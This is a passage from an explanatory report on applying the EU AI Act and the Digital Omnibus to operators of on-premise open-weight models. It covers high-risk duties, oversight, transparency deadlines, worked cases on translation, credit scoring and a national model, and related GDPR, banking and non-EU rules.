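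For high-risk uses, the duty to share information returns in another form. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this rule and added fines for breaking it. It is unclear how a bank would sign such an agreement with a developer that lets anyone download its weights, and the developer could argue that uploading a file doesn't make it the bank's supplier. A cautious bank would choose a developer or model-support firm that is willing to sign.

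An open-source licence gives finished systems even less relief from the Act. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception surprisingly limited because it doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

### Duties for high-risk uses

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including decisions on benefits, credit, hiring and asylum. Systems in regulated products form a second high-risk group. For example, a hospital assistant that proposes drug doses could count as a medical device and so be high-risk, while one that only edits the wording of letters probably wouldn't.

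The table matches the main requirements of the Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) to the tools described in earlier sections.

| Requirement | Tools that help | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Safety tests before and after each change | Decide which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Checks on the fine-tuning and test data | Reveal what the developer trained the model on |
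| Logging (Article 12) | Decision traces | Record requests that bypass the software |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Escalation, a well-designed review screen, a stop button | Make a tired reviewer notice an error |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Tests on local questions, abstention, guard models, limits on tools | Determine what error rate is good enough |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | Random samples, alarms, stored logs | Give staff the time and authority to step in |
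| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Error rates for each affected group | Judge whether the use is justified |

Data quality is the hardest requirement to meet for operators who start from downloaded weights. The Act requires good training, validation and test data, but most developers of open models don't publish their training data in enough detail to check. If an operator develops its system without training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data, and an office that uses a downloaded model unchanged could argue that this applies to it. An office that fine-tunes the model has to meet the standard at least for its own examples. It is unclear whether it is also responsible for the quality of the trillions of tokens the developer used.

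Article 15 requires the provider to achieve and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify a figure. An operator that has never tested its model on local questions has no accuracy level to declare, so the measurement tools are useful legally as well as technically.

Article 14 mentions people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, as the radiologists did when reading mammograms. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of this tendency and can override or stop the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns firms that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. To prove it, a firm needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened.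 This list doesn't include evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes, which planted errors would provide.

Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before launch, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. They must also run a quality management system and keep their documentation for ten years. Outside bodies are involved mainly with biometric systems and regulated products. Once a high-risk system is in use, authorities can demand its documentation and data, and sometimes its source code. Fines for companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined.

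The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and retain the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell their workers about the system in advance, and people have a right to know when it helps decide their cases. If the deployer suspects a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

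These rules rely on the provider and the deployer to check each other. When one office is both, it writes the instructions it has to follow and receives its own incident reports. The authority is then the only outside body that learns of a serious incident, and only if the office reports it.

The fundamental rights impact assessment applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how they would respond to that harm. Software can supply error rates by language or age group, but whether a 2% error rate is tolerable for people claiming disability benefits is a political and legal judgement that a person has to sign. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection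 assessment.

### Telling people, and the security exception

Article 50, the main transparency rule, has applied since August 2026, including to systems that aren't high-risk. A benefits assistant must make clear to citizens that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Systems that generate text must also mark it as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. Downloaded weights don't usually do this, so the operator, as provider, would have to add the marking. Systems that don't substantially alter the meaning of the user's input are exempt from marking, and a faithful translation tool could plausibly claim this exemption. If an office publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

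The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. A defence ministry's translator for intelligence reports falls outside the Act, but would come under it if the ministry also used it for civilian job applications. The Act also covers ordinary policing, although national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, as Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes. The exception also excludes many of the air-gapped systems that outsiders already find hardest to inspect.

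### Dates and missing standards

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and left most other dates alone.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August |
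| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems that public authorities already had |

A high-risk system that is already in service when the duties begin stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design. This exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for private firms.

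This gives a bank a reason to put its system into service by November 2027 and then leave it unchanged. That incentive is bad for safety, because new weights may fix faults or make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. But if installing them counts as a significant change, the bank would have to meet the full set of duties. Security patches are less likely to count as a change of design, though a cautious legal department could delay those too.

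The EU gave late standards as one reason for the postponement. In July 2026 it acknowledged that the standards and many national authorities were delayed, and that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Harmonised standards turn phrases like "appropriate accuracy" into procedures, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, discussed in the last section, doesn't create this presumption. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also late. They were planned for February 2026, but *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, still described them as a draft in July. Until the standards arrive, an operator's best preparation is to keep its own test results, logs and reasons for each decision, because it will probably need them under any standard.

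### A translator, a credit tool and a national model

Suppose a ministry in an EU country runs a translation tool like Ticino's, using an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by a local firm. (Ticino is in Switzerland, where the Act generally doesn't apply.) The ministry puts its own name on the tool, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer. The fine-tuning is far too small to make anyone a model provider. When the tool translates ordinary letters, the ministry has few duties under the Act beyond transparency and staff training. The Digital Omnibus has softened the training duty. The ministry must now take measures to support staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

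If the migration office uses the same tool on asylum files, that use falls in an area covered by Annex III. A system that does only preparatory work can still avoid the high-risk category, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act gives translating initial documents as an example. The ministry would have to document why the tool qualifies and register it. If the ministry later let the tool point out contradictions in an applicant's story, the work would no longer count as preparatory, and all the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, or from August 2030 for a tool that was already in use and hadn't changed significantly.

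A translation error can decide an asylum case, even though the exemption rests on the idea that translation doesn't decide anything. In the earlier example of the PDF with hidden text, the translator left out a criminal conviction. It could just as easily leave out an account of torture, and the official who reads the translation might never know. The ministry should therefore check translated asylum files more carefully than the Act requires.

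Suppose a bank downloads a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on old loan files and uses it to rate applicants. Scoring people's creditworthiness is high-risk, and The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses now due to comply on 2 December 2027. The bank built the system for its own use, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer, including the fundamental rights assessment, though it isn't a model provider. Financial institutions can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules, and they can keep the logs with their other financial records.

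Old loan files reflect past prejudice, so the bank should compare its tool's error rates for different groups. Until recently, banks had little clear legal basis for using data on ethnicity to check whether their tools treated ethnic groups differently. The Digital Omnibus now allows both providers and deployers to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The bank should also consider whether it needs a language model to produce the score. A conventional statistical model is much easier to test and explain, and the language model could be limited to extracting figures from documents, where a person can check them.

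Finally, suppose a public consortium trains a national model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under an open licence. By the same formula, training took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough for a general-purpose model but below the systemic-risk threshold. The consortium needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission's view is that a free release can count as placing a model on the market, though the consortium might argue otherwise because the Act refers to commercial activity. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a model meant for ministries and firms is unlikely to qualify.

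The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large training run as one model. If the first version came out before August 2025, the consortium has until August 2027 to comply, even for a version it releases now. The consortium's compliance doesn't cover the systems other people build with the model. A ministry that uses the model to assess benefit claims has to meet the high-risk duties itself, and it may ask the consortium for the written agreement that Article 25 requires. The consortium could prepare a standard agreement to reduce the work for both sides.

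### Data protection and bank supervision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an operator processes personal data, however harmless the system's purpose. Even on-premise, the operator needs a legal basis, must collect no more data than it needs and must assess high-risk processing in advance. Fine-tuning makes compliance harder because a model can memorise the files it is trained on. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a citizen has the right to have a case file erased, deleting the file may not be enough when the office has trained its model on it. It is safer to have the system search the files when someone asks a question, instead of training the model on them, because the office can then delete a file from the search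 index.

GDPR can apply to the bank's tool before the AI Act does. GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Having a loan officer sign whatever the model recommends therefore doesn't free the bank from this restriction.

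Bank supervisors have had rules on the risk of faulty models since long before language models. US regulators issued influential guidance in 2011, and since 2024 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its principles, SS1/23, to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. These banks must list their models, grade them by risk, monitor them and have people who didn't build a model validate it, even if it comes from a third party. For an operator that might hide faults from itself, this independent validation is more useful than anything in the AI Act's self-assessment. But validators need to know how a model was built, and for most open-weight models they will have to rely on tests instead.

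### Rules outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one and includes loan screening and decisions on public services. Those who offer such AI must tell users about it, manage its risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The duties are aimed at organisations that provide AI products or services, so an internal translation tool would probably fall outside them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would worry a bank less than its customers' reaction. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

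Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making regulates federal departments as operators. A department that uses software to make or support decisions about people must complete an impact assessment, publish the result and assign the system one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, experts must review the system and a person must make the final decision. These duties apply whether the department downloaded, bought or built the model, which avoids the EU's difficulty in determining who the provider is. But the government largely checks its own compliance, and the directive doesn't cover banks or hospitals.

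The American state laws on frontier AI rarely apply to operators of small models. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that few known models, all of them closed, have reached or are expected to reach this level. Training the 8-billion-parameter example took about 1/140 of that, and even a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need only a tenth. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also target large developers of frontier models. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many banks earn more than that, but running or fine-tuning a small model doesn't make them frontier developers.

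### Too much or too little

Critics who think the Act is too burdensome can now cite the EU's own admission. A town hall with two programmers that applies an open model to its benefits rules may face nearly the same duties as a multinational. The simplified paperwork for small businesses probably doesn't help, because the EU's definition of a small business generally excludes bodies under public control. If the town buys a finished product instead, the vendor takes on most of the duties. The Act thus makes it harder to build a sovereign system than to buy one, and some offices will do neither and leave their staff to use consumer chatbots. Researchers have a related complaint, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that an open licence gives scientists who publish models only partial relief.

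This criticism is fair about the declarations and registers, but less fair about the other requirements. A careful benefits office would test on local questions, keep logs and train reviewers even if no law required it, and losing an allowance harms a citizen just as much when the office is small.

The opposite complaint is that the Act leaves too much to the operator. It sets no maximum error rate, most providers assess themselves, and a private system that predates the deadline can stay exempt indefinitely. The list of high-risk uses also misses harm from ordinary tools. Of the three cases above, the translator's errors are the hardest for the affected person to notice, yet the Act attaches the fewest duties to it. Requiring public bodies to check a random sample of translations that affect someone's rights, and to publish the error rate, would be a better remedy than more paperwork for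 every translator. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, but it can't learn much about translation errors while nobody has to count them.
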